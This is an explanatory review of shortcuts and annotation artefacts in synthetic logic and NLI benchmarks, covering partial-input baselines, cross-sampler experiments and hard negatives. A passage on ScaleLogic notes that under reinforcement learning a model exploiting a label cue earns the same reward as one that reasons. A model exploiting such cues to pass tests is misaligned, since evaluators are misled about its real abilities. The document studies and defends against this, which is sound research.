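# Shortcuts and annotation artefacts in synthetic reasoning benchmarks, and the design of negative examples to remove them

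## How synthetic reasoning problems get their labels, and what a shortcut is

A synthetic reasoning benchmark is a test set of reasoning problems that a program generates. Each problem consists of some statements to assume true, another statement to judge, and a label giving the correct judgement, such as "provable" or "not provable". Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well language models reason and to train them. They are attractive because a program can produce any number of problems at a chosen difficulty and label each one correctly with almost no extra work.

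Even when a benchmark's labels are correct, a model can sometimes guess them without reasoning. For example, if the provable problems tend to be longer than the unprovable ones, a model can score well by using length alone. Researchers look for such differences and redesign the unprovable problems (the negative examples) to differ from the provable ones in their logic and as little as possible in anything else. A negative example that closely resembles a positive one is called a hard negative.

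Synthetic test items are also common outside logic. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. Their checklist for benchmark makers includes verifying every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets.

### One small problem

Most of the vocabulary fits on a problem of four sentences:

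> Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep. Query: Rex is a fep.

The first three sentences are the premises. "Rex is a dax" is a fact, a statement about one individual. "Every dax is a wug" and "Every wug is a fep" are rules, which let us infer one property from another. "Dax", "wug" and "fep" are predicates, words for properties that an individual has or lacks. The last sentence is the query, the statement that the model must judge. In natural language inference, the older task of judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another, the query is called the "hypothesis".

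The nonsense words keep a model from answering from memory. A model that has read about cats and mammals could answer "Is Rex a mammal?" that way, but it has read nothing about wugs. The benchmark PrOntoQA, from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), includes problems of this kind, with premises such as "Zumpuses are tumpuses". The nonsense words don't affect the logic, because whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the sentences. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) rely on the same point in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, where they fill their problems with random statements about hamburgers and earthquakes.

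Premises entail a query when the query must be true if all the premises are. The three premises about Rex entail that Rex is a fep, and the proof takes two steps, where the sign ⊢ means "derives":

- dax(Rex), ∀x (dax(x) → wug(x)) ⊢ wug(Rex)
- wug(Rex), ∀x (wug(x) → fep(x)) ⊢ fep(Rex)

A proof tree shows this reasoning as a diagram, with the query at the root, the three premises as leaves, and "Rex is a wug" between them as an intermediate conclusion. The tree has depth two because its longest chain has two steps. Larger problems can have many proofs of the same query. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reports over 3,000 for some questions in a dataset whose proofs are at most five steps deep.

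### True, false and unknown

Suppose the query is "Rex is a blick". The premises never mention blicks, so no proof exists, and the right label depends on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises do not prove is labelled false. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that there is no 3 a.m. train because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, the premises may be incomplete, and a statement they neither prove nor refute is labelled "unknown". The two conventions label four queries about Rex as follows.

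| Query | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Rex is a fep | true | proved |
| Rex is not a fep | false | disproved |
| Rex is a blick | false | unknown |
| Rex is not a blick | true | unknown |

Tafjord and colleagues released versions of their data under both conventions. The open-world version uses the labels True, False and Unknown. Morishita and colleagues label the same three cases "proved", "disproved" and "unknown".

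In the closed-world column, "False" covers both statements that the premises refute and statements that they neither prove nor refute. "True" is mixed as well, since some statements follow from the premises while others, such as "Rex is not a blick", are labelled true only because there is no proof that Rex is a blick. A negative example is a problem whose query does not follow from the premises, so a closed-world label alone is not enough to identify one.

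### Two ways to get a label

The obvious procedure is to write the premises first and then work out what follows. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built the RuleTaker datasets this way in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their program draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. A solver, a program that carries out logical deduction, applies the rules until they produce nothing new and lists each conclusion with its proof. The program then picks statements as queries, labelling them true if they are on the solver's list and false otherwise. A statement with no proof has no proof tree, so Clark and colleagues take its depth from the point at which attempted proofs fail.

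The program also puts "not" in front of some queries. Negating a proven conclusion gives a false query. It also negates half of the unproven statements and labels the results true, for diversity, according to Clark and colleagues. Without these, the word "not" would reveal the label. With them, "not" appears in as many true queries as false ones where the premises contain no negation.

Morishita and colleagues point out that when a generator writes the premises first, the proofs are whichever ones happen to arise from random statements. The designer cannot control their depth, the number of premises they use, or the kinds of logical step they contain. Their own generator therefore builds the proof first. It chains randomly chosen deduction rules into a proof tree, then turns the tree into a problem according to the intended label. For "proved", the query is the root of the tree, for "disproved"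 it is the root's negation, and for "unknown" the program removes some of the leaves.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleLogic, a more recent generator that also constructs its labels. ScaleLogic starts from a conclusion and builds backwards. For the Rex problem, such a program would begin with "Rex is a fep", introduce "wug" to support it, then "dax" to support that, and stop at the required depth. Because each step introduces a new predicate, each conclusion has exactly one proof. The program builds several such trees and damages one premise in every tree but one. The model must then identify the conclusion that still follows.

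Constructed labels can be wrong if the code has a bug, so Wang and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on 1,000 problems from every configuration they used, and all of them passed. This check tests whether the labels are correct, but not whether a model can guess them. To remove the clues they foresaw a model using to guess, they gave the predicates new random words in every problem, chose at random which premise to damage, and shuffled the premises and answer options.

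Both procedures can leave statistical patterns in the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tried both on one family of simple logic problems. One of their samplers, the procedures that draw problems from the family, picks facts and rules at random and computes the label. The other first marks every predicate true or false at random, then picks facts and rules that agree with the marks. If it has marked "wug" true and "blick" false, it cannot add "Every wug is a blick". Either sampler can produce any problem in the family, but each yields its own patterns, and models trained on problems from one did badly on problems from the other.

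### Artefact, cue and shortcut

Concern about such traces developed in work on human-written sentences. The makers of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Workers in a hurry fell into habits. For the true sentence they replaced "dog" with "animal", for the uncertain one they added a purpose, and for the false one they used "nobody" or described people as sleeping. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) named these patterns annotation artefacts and showed that a simple classifier could often pick the label from the second sentence alone.

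Some of the habits probably came from the instructions. The guidelines paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly tied to entailment. As Gururangan and colleagues stress, the fault lies in the distribution of the whole sample, so each example can still be correct. This makes the fault awkward to repair. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a marker of the other two labels.

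A surface cue is any property of the text that correlates with the label and that a model can use without reasoning. An annotation artefact is a surface cue created by the way people or a program wrote the examples. Suppose a program makes all its negatives by deleting one premise from problems like the one about Rex. Positives then have three premises and negatives have two, so a model can get the label by counting sentences. Zhang and colleagues argue that some correlations, such as the one between the number of rules and provability, are inherent to logic problems and don't come from careless writing.

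A shortcut is a rule by which a model uses a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the layout changed.

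The example shows why an ordinary test set offers little protection against shortcuts. Researchers usually generate one large batch of problems and split it at random into training and test sets. Any cue in the training set is then also in the test set, so a high test score doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or counting sentences. Finding out requires test problems from a different distribution.

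Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a particular model learns. The two need separate evidence, as PrOntoQA shows. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) noticed that a simple procedure solves every problem in the PrOntoQA data they used: start from the named individual and, wherever the path forks, move to the concept with the most onward links, which is also the one the text mentions most. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpuses link to two further concepts and lorpuses to one, so the procedure picks "vumpus", which leads to the answer. This shows that the data contain an opportunity for a shortcut, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave open whether the models in their study used it.

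The term is now used more loosely. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) applies "shortcut" to any correlation or surface heuristic that mimics multi-step reasoning without the underlying computation, including a direct association between a question and a remembered fact. This definition concerns what happens inside the model. The older definition is more useful for benchmark designers, because they can test for the shortcuts it describes by changing the problems.

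### The program as careless annotator

There is good reason to expect a program to leave clues to the label in the problems it generates, as crowd workers do, even though it lacks their impatience and favourite words. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the words most strongly associated with a label in the human-written data were not very frequent, which they attributed to workers using many different heuristics. A generator uses the same procedure every time for a given label, so any trace the procedure leaves may appear in every problem with that label.

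Language models offer an intermediate case. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that the SNLI crowd workers had received. A classifier that saw only the resulting hypotheses identified the label 86 to 96% of the time, against 72% for the human-written ones. "Sleeping", the most common strong marker of contradiction in the human data, occurred 1,747 times there, while "swimming" occurred 16,281 times in GPT-4's data. Stronger cues would be expected when a single model that repeats the same wording replaces many human writers. The exact figures may not carry over to newer models, because the ones tested are fairly old and the study used their output unfiltered.

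Shortcuts may also go unnoticed because nobody reads the examples. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, speculated that fill-in-the-blank datasets made by programs are especially prone to overlooked weaknesses, because they can come into wide use without anyone spending many hours reading them. Datasets made by logic generators seem at least as prone to this, since each RuleTaker dataset has 100,000 examples and they are tedious to read.

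Shortcuts matter more when the problems are used for training. Wang and colleagues use ScaleLogic for reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for a correct final answer and its steps are not checked. A model that relied on a reliably predictive cue would get the same reward as one that worked out a proof.

### Memorised items and irrelevant text

Shortcuts of this sort depend on label leakage, where the text of a problem gives away its label. Two other failures are often discussed alongside leakage, but they need different remedies.

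Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test items during training and remembers them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measure it by comparing a model's accuracy on the original wording and on a paraphrase. Models deliberately trained on the test set did about 19 percentage points better on the original, after a correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases. Using the paraphrases barely changed the ranking of 47 public models. Contamination and label leakage both inflate scores, but paraphrasing does little to remove a cue in a problem's structure. For example, a reworded Rex problem still has three premises. New problems from the same generator prevent a model from relying on remembered answers, but they still contain all the same cues.

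The other is distraction, which lowers scores. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam and found that an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy as much for models that reason by default as for models with no reasoning mode. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer as the irrelevant material became more similar to the question. A distracted model fails a problem it could otherwise solve, whereas a model using a shortcut gets credit for a problem it may be unable to solve.

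Distractors are easy to confuse with shortcuts. A distractor is an irrelevant premise that the designer of a logic benchmark adds on purpose. For example, adding "Every wug is a blick" to the Rex problem does not change whether Rex is a fep. Distractors can help hide a cue, for instance by evening out the number of sentences in positives and negatives. But if the program adds them to negatives more often than to positives, their presence becomes a cue.

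## Audits that hide part of the problem

An easy way to look for a cue is to remove information a model needs to reason and measure how well it still does. If we remove the premises of the Rex problem and keep only the query, "Rex is a fep", nobody can work out whether it follows. A classifier that still picks the right label more often than chance must be using cues in the queries themselves. Researchers call a classifier given only part of the input a partial-input baseline, or a hypothesis-only baseline if that part is the hypothesis.

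Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

The score of a model trained on only part of each problem needs to be compared with the score from guessing and the score of a similar model trained on whole problems. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on SNLI in both ways. It labelled 89.4% of examples correctly with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Guessing gives about 33%. Román Jaimes argues that models should have to beat 61.6% on SNLI,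 because a score between 33% and 61.6% probably doesn't reflect any inference.

Some researchers skip the training and prompt an existing language model with the premises left out. This is quicker, but it is a much weaker test for synthetic data.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that represents a text by its single words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied text, it scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on unseen ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

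To find the words responsible, they measured how much more often each word occurs with a label than it would if the two were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

They also added 100 to each raw count, which keeps rare words from topping the list by accident. Besides the negation in contradictions and the purpose clauses in neutral hypotheses, they found that adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" pointed to the neutral label. Length was also informative, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. Individual phrases can predict a label perfectly. In the SNLI training data, Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is", all labelled contradiction.

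Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap is consistent with their conclusion that such models rely heavily on artefacts, although the hard examples might also need more difficult inferences.

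The measured size of a leak depends on the classifier used to test for it. On the same corpus, Feng and colleagues got 70.1% from hypotheses alone with the language model BERT, more than either fastText or ELECTRA-Small. A partial-input score is therefore a lower bound on how much the visible part reveals about the label, and a better classifier may find more.

### Proof steps in HolStep

A hypothesis on its own should not reveal whether it follows from a hidden premise, so the SNLI result clearly points to a fault in the data. HolStep is harder to judge. *HOLSTEP* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) introduced this dataset, built from 11,400 proofs in HOL Light, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. Work on a proof produces many intermediate statements, some of which turn out to be unnecessary. HolStep contains about 2.2 million of these statements, half used in the final proof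 and half unused, and the task is to classify each as used or unused.

Kaliszyk and colleagues trained one set of models on the statement alone and another on the statement together with the theorem to be proved. The best model in each set scored 83%, against 50% for guessing. A logistic regression given only the tokens in a statement, without their order, scored 71%.

One explanation is that superficial features of the negative examples help reveal their label. Useful steps average 95 tokens and useless ones 77, so length alone gives some information about whether a step is useful. The useless steps include by-products of automated proof search, which may have a typical form that has little to do with their mathematical worth.

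The other explanation is that some useful steps can be recognised without seeing the theorem. A statement like "x = x" will rarely help prove anything, whereas a general inequality might help in many proofs. Someone who knows a library of mathematics well could presumably sort many of its statements this way. If so, the classifiers have learned a real difference between useful and unhelpful steps, and a theorem prover could use it to discard unpromising ones, which is one of the uses Kaliszyk and colleagues had in mind.

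The published scores don't show which of these explanations is right. A better test would use statements that were needed in one proof and unused in another. A model that receives only the statement has to give the same answer both times, so it could score no better than 50% on such pairs. Whichever explanation is right, a score of 83% on HolStep is not evidence that a model has related a step to a theorem. Kaliszyk and colleagues describe their models as matching patterns of characters or tokens without any logical reasoning.

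The tie at 83% also doesn't prove that the theorem is uninformative, because the networks converted the step and the theorem into vectors separately before combining them. A better design might have extracted more information from the pair.

### Answer strings and answer choices

The same difficulty arises with TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In its revised version a model chooses between one true and one false answer to each question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, hid the questions and reduced each answer to six features:

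- the number of negation words
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the variety of the vocabulary

A logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Its AUC was 0.715, so it would rank a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one about 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the signal came from negation. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones.

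Some of this is legitimate, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because "no" is often the honest reply to a question that assumes a misconception. That justification doesn't apply to HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the six features give an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same fault because 10,000 of its 14,900 test items come from HaluEval QA.

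Namjoo and colleagues also propose a repair, Audit-Prune. It scores each pair of answers by how strongly the pair reinforces the cues the classifier uses. It then removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC falls below a chosen threshold. Finally, it puts back any removed pairs that the threshold still allows. With a threshold of 0.53, this reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The rankings of 14 open-weight models on the smaller and full sets correlated at 0.915, which is towards the low end of what random subsets of that size produce.

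To test whether the pruning mattered, they wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the style that true answers usually have in TruthfulQA. They then trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of several language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier scored 26.7% on the new pairs after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the pruned one, which is still worse than guessing. The two training sets gave similar results on 131 other pairs, written by a language model told to write naturally and not to steer negation, hedging or length either way.

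Pruning also changed the benchmark's mix of topics, keeping only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition. And it removes only the cues the auditor thought to measure. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier example, SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose wrong answers were selected to fool a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily.

A broader test gives a language model all the answer choices but not the question. Namjoo and colleagues describe one by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B in this way and reached 83% on the revised TruthfulQA, 14 points more than the six features achieve. The extra points may not come from subtler cues, because a language model can often recognise a false statement about the world without seeing the question. This makes choices-only scores on factual benchmarks hard to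 interpret. The six features are cruder, but a benchmark designer can use them to identify what to fix.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) extends the method to records of AI agents at work. It examines benchmarks for identifying which step caused an agent's run to fail, using baselines that are given only the position of each step. On τ-bench, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. Where few failures have such a step, the label usually marks where the agent gave up, and a rule that always picks the last step is nearly always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, the accuracy of positional rules fell almost to chance, so the positional cue seems to have come from the labelling convention.

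### Synthetic logic benchmarks

Logic problems with invented predicates avoid much of the ambiguity found in HolStep and TruthfulQA, because nothing about the world makes "Rex is a fep" more likely to be provable than "Rex is a blick". If a classifier can label such queries without the premises, it has learned a pattern in how the generator produced them.

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning benchmarks by giving GPT-4 the questions without the premises and asking it to answer from prior knowledge. The first three in the table are synthetic, and people wrote the other two.

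| Benchmark | GPT-4 without premises | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| JustLogic | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| ProofWriter | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| CLUTRR | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| FOLIO | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.1% | 25.0% |

The human-written benchmarks do worse on this test, partly because they contain questions that a model can answer from background knowledge, such as one in FOLIO about Olympic medals. The synthetic benchmarks have shortcuts too, but the test found almost none and missed large cues in two of the benchmarks.

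Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, found a shortcut in ProofWriter. Among the test problems whose query the premises either prove or refute, 96% of the refuted queries contain a negation, compared with 7% of the proved ones. A rule that answers "refuted" when the query is negated and "proved" otherwise scores 94.5% without using the premises.

This is surprising at first, because the RuleTaker generator, which ProofWriter builds on, was designed to balance the word "not" between true and false queries. The imbalance probably comes from the change from a closed to an open world. In a closed world, a query like "Rex is not a blick" counts as true if the premises don't prove that Rex is a blick, and such queries offset the false ones that contain "not". In an open world they become "unknown". Among the queries that remain true or false, those containing "not" are then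 false unless the premises prove something negative, such as "No wug is a zorp". The same sentences can therefore be balanced under one convention and badly unbalanced under the other.

JustLogic has its own cue, which Chen and colleagues report among its limitations. Its program fills logical structures with sentences from a large database, such as "Doors are solids". For true and false problems, the query is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its content always appears in the premises. For "uncertain" problems, the query is an unrelated sentence on the same topic. The program also wraps the query in a stock phrase, such as "The claim that ... holds true", in 94.2% and 99.1% of problems in the true and false classes, but in only 37.9% of uncertain ones. A rule that uses both differences, without reasoning, scores 79.6%. GPT-4o scores 65.6% when prompted to reason step by step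 over the full problems.

The stock phrases are visible in the query alone. On those figures, if the three labels are equally common, a rule that answers "uncertain" when the phrase is missing and otherwise always gives the same determinate answer would be right a little over half the time. GPT-4 scored 33.7% from the same queries because it was answering from its knowledge of the world, which doesn't connect a missing stock phrase with uncertainty. A model can learn that connection only from labelled examples from the benchmark, and the prompt contained at most ten. A prompted test is a reasonable way to find out whether models can answer from background knowledge, but finding the traces of a generator takes a classifier trained on the generator's output, or a count of how often phrases appear with each label.

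An audit that hides most of the premises can reveal as much as one that hides all of them. Juran and colleagues audited Boxes, a synthetic test that describes objects being put into seven boxes and moved around, then asks what a box contains. In the basic version, the last sentence that names an object always gives its final location, so a model can ignore the rest of the object's history, however many moves the story contains. A harder version moves the contents of a box without naming them. In that version, answering from the last mention scores 82% with one operation and 54% with five or more.

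Cues like these can also distort research on training data. Juran and colleagues tested whether models learn more from problems that truly require many proof steps. Their first comparison suggested that they do, with a gain of 11 percentage points on one test. But in the training set with more required steps, a negated query was also a stronger sign that the premises refuted it. After balancing negation in both training sets, they found no reliable difference on any test in how well the models distinguished proved queries from refuted ones.

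### A high score does not prove that models use the cue

It is tempting to read a high partial-input score as proof that models trained on the whole problem are cheating. Suppose that in some benchmark every refuted query contains "not" and no proved query does. A query-only classifier scores 100%, and so does a model that works out every proof. The baseline shows that the first strategy is available, but has no bearing on which one a full-input model has learned. A problem that breaks the pattern can tell them apart:

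> Rex is a dax. No dax is a zorp. Query: Rex is not a zorp.

The query follows from the premises, so a reasoning model labels it "proved", while a model that relies on "not" labels it "refuted".

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran an experiment of this kind on SNLI. Their RoBERTa model scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They took 300 examples that simple classifiers had labelled correctly, the ones most likely to contain a cue, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, about a girl walking an ox in a green field, but follows from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

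RoBERTa gave the new correct answer 76 to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and failed, so RoBERTa was mostly using the premise, even though its training data was full of artefacts.

That result covers one model and two related datasets, and it doesn't hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models on ten datasets by replacing the premise, or its equivalent, with one from a random other example. The two parts are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. How often models did so depended mainly on the dataset. As the prompt included more worked examples,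 GPT-3 became more accurate on the ordinary test but less sensitive to the swap, a problem that accuracy alone would have hidden.

Elazar and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to delete the premise and see whether a full-input model keeps its answer. The model wasn't trained on inputs without a premise, so its answer may reflect the unfamiliar input more than any reliance on the hypothesis. It is better to keep the problem complete and change one thing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge agents' failures, by editing a record so that a cue moves while the actual error stays in place.

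When rewriting problems is impractical, researchers can sort the existing ones by whether the cue gives the right answer. Juran and colleagues did this for ProofWriter. Models trained on standard synthetic proofs had beaten models trained on the team's more varied mixture of problems. On the 22 test problems where the negation cue gives the wrong answer, the models trained on the mixture did better, by 17 percentage points for the smallest model and 10 for the largest. The exact margins are uncertain with so few problems, but the reversal suggests that the original lead came largely from the cue.

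### A chance score does not prove that the data are clean

The opposite mistake is to treat a benchmark as free of shortcuts because a partial-input baseline fails on it. Some cues are visible only when both parts are present. Suppose a careless generator starts the premises with either "Note" or "Recall" and the query with either "So" or "Thus", in these combinations:

| | Query starts with "So" | Query starts with "Thus" |
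|---|---|---|
| Premises start with "Note" | provable | not provable |
| Premises start with "Recall" | not provable | provable |

If the four combinations are equally common, each opening word occurs equally often with each label, so a classifier that receives only the premises or only the query can do no better than guess. A classifier that receives both can get every problem right from the two opening words. Feng and colleagues built a three-label version of this shortcut by adding code words to SNLI.

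"Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines" also reports a natural case in SNLI. Giving a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". People facing a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling, so the classifier correctly predicted contradiction.

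Synthetic logic benchmarks are especially prone to cues of this type. In the Rex problem, "fep" appears in the premises and "blick" does not. If a program makes all its unprovable queries from unused predicates, a model can find the label by checking whether the query's predicate appears in the premises. A query-only baseline would stay at chance if every problem used new nonsense words. The unrelated queries in JustLogic are a real example. An audit that hides the premises would also miss the cue in PrOntoQA, where the right path runs through the concepts with the most links.

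An auditor can catch some of these cues by testing crude rules that use the whole problem, such as word overlap between query and premises. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses that were not entailed. But Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such rule in advance. They argue that someone who could write all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

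## Experiments that change only how the problems are sampled

Researchers can test for shortcuts without first listing the possible cues. They train a model on problems from one sampler and test it on problems from another, keeping the task, vocabulary and sentence templates the same. Logical reasoning should work on both sets, but a shortcut may fail on the second.

### The claim that transformers can emulate a reasoner

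Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer (the type of neural network used in current language models), to label RuleTaker problems true or false. It scored 99% on new problems from the same generator. A version trained on proofs of at most three steps still scored 97.6% on questions that needed five steps. They concluded that transformers can "reliably emulate the i/o behavior of a formal reasoner", and left open whether this counts as reasoning.

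Some of Clark and colleagues' other results fit this conclusion less well. When they deleted a sentence that every proof of a query needed, the model's answer should have changed from true to false, but it changed only 81% of the time. They also hand-wrote several sets of rules about electrical circuits. On the most complex set, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while one trained on proofs of at most one step scored 97.5%. They traced almost all of the first model's extra errors to a kind of query that their generator had rarely produced.

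The test on longer proofs could not settle the question because the same program generated the premises and probably left most of the same cues in them.

### A problem class that BERT can solve

Zhang and colleagues designed SimpleLogic to remove other explanations for failure. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and consists of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, then sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"). The query is true if it follows from the premises and false otherwise. The problems contain no negation, and they stay within fixed limits:

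- 5 to 30 predicates, taken from a list of 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings play no role
- at most four times as many rules as predicates, each with one to three conditions and a single conclusion
- at least one fact, and at most as many facts as predicates
- a depth of 0 to 6, where a provable query of depth 0 is simply one of the facts

A model might fail on such problems because its network is too small or has the wrong structure. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand and proved that BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. BERT-base, the version they used, has 12 layers, so it can solve problems that need up to ten steps.

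The first layer of this hand-built model converts each rule into three conditions and a conclusion, adding dummy conditions that are always true if the rule has fewer than three. Every later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, the procedure of applying all the rules whose conditions are already proved. It looks up each condition among the conclusions and gets a value between 0.8 and 1 if the condition is proved, or between 0 and 0.2 if it is not. It then adds the three values to get s and computes

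v = 10 · [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, which makes v equal to 1 and marks the conclusion as proved. If any condition is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2 and v is 0. The hand-built model solved every problem of up to ten steps. Suitable weights therefore exist, although the proof gives no assurance that training will find them.

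### The two samplers on a small case

Sampling uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems would be useless in practice, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues' two samplers therefore choose a problem's size first. Rule-Priority then generates the premises before the labels, while Label-Priority starts with the labels.

Suppose a problem has six predicates, A to F. Rule-Priority might pick B and C as facts and then write three random rules:

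- A and B → D
- B → E
- B and C → F

Forward chaining proves E from B, and F from B and C. It can't prove D, because nothing proves A. So B, C, E and F are true, A and D are false, and a randomly chosen query gets its predicate's label.

Label-Priority might start by labelling B, C, E and F true and A and D false. It then makes B and C facts and adds rules consistent with those labels, such as "A and B → D", which does not prove D because A is false. The resulting problem may be identical to one generated by Rule-Priority.

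The full version of Label-Priority also sorts the predicates into layers. Each predicate above the bottom layer is the conclusion of at least one rule, whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same mark as the predicate. A false predicate above the bottom layer therefore has a chain of rules leading to it, as a true one does, but its chain starts from predicates that are not facts. In a Rule-Priority problem, by contrast, a query may be unprovable because no rule has it as a conclusion.

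### Accuracy across samplers

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 at every depth, and trained a separate BERT-base model on each set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
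| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Models fail the test in both directions. A model that had mastered Label-Priority problems fell to 53.0% accuracy on Rule-Priority problems at depth 2, though it should have found them easy if Label-Priority problems were merely harder.

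The two models fail in different ways, though. The one trained on Rule-Priority is nearly perfect on short Label-Priority proofs and gets steadily worse as they lengthen. It may have learned a sound procedure for a few steps and used statistical patterns beyond that. The model trained on Label-Priority does poorly even at depth 1 but improves from depth 2 to depth 6, whereas a model that could handle only a few steps would be expected to get worse. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, noticed that the share of false queries in the data grows with depth. A model that tends to answer "false" would therefore score better on deeper problems, which could explain this pattern.

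Enström and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the same settings and random seeds. Both failures reappeared, but the scores varied a good deal. Their model trained on Label-Priority got 92.5% on Rule-Priority problems of depth 1, compared with 66.9% in the original, so the direction of these results is more reliable than any single score.

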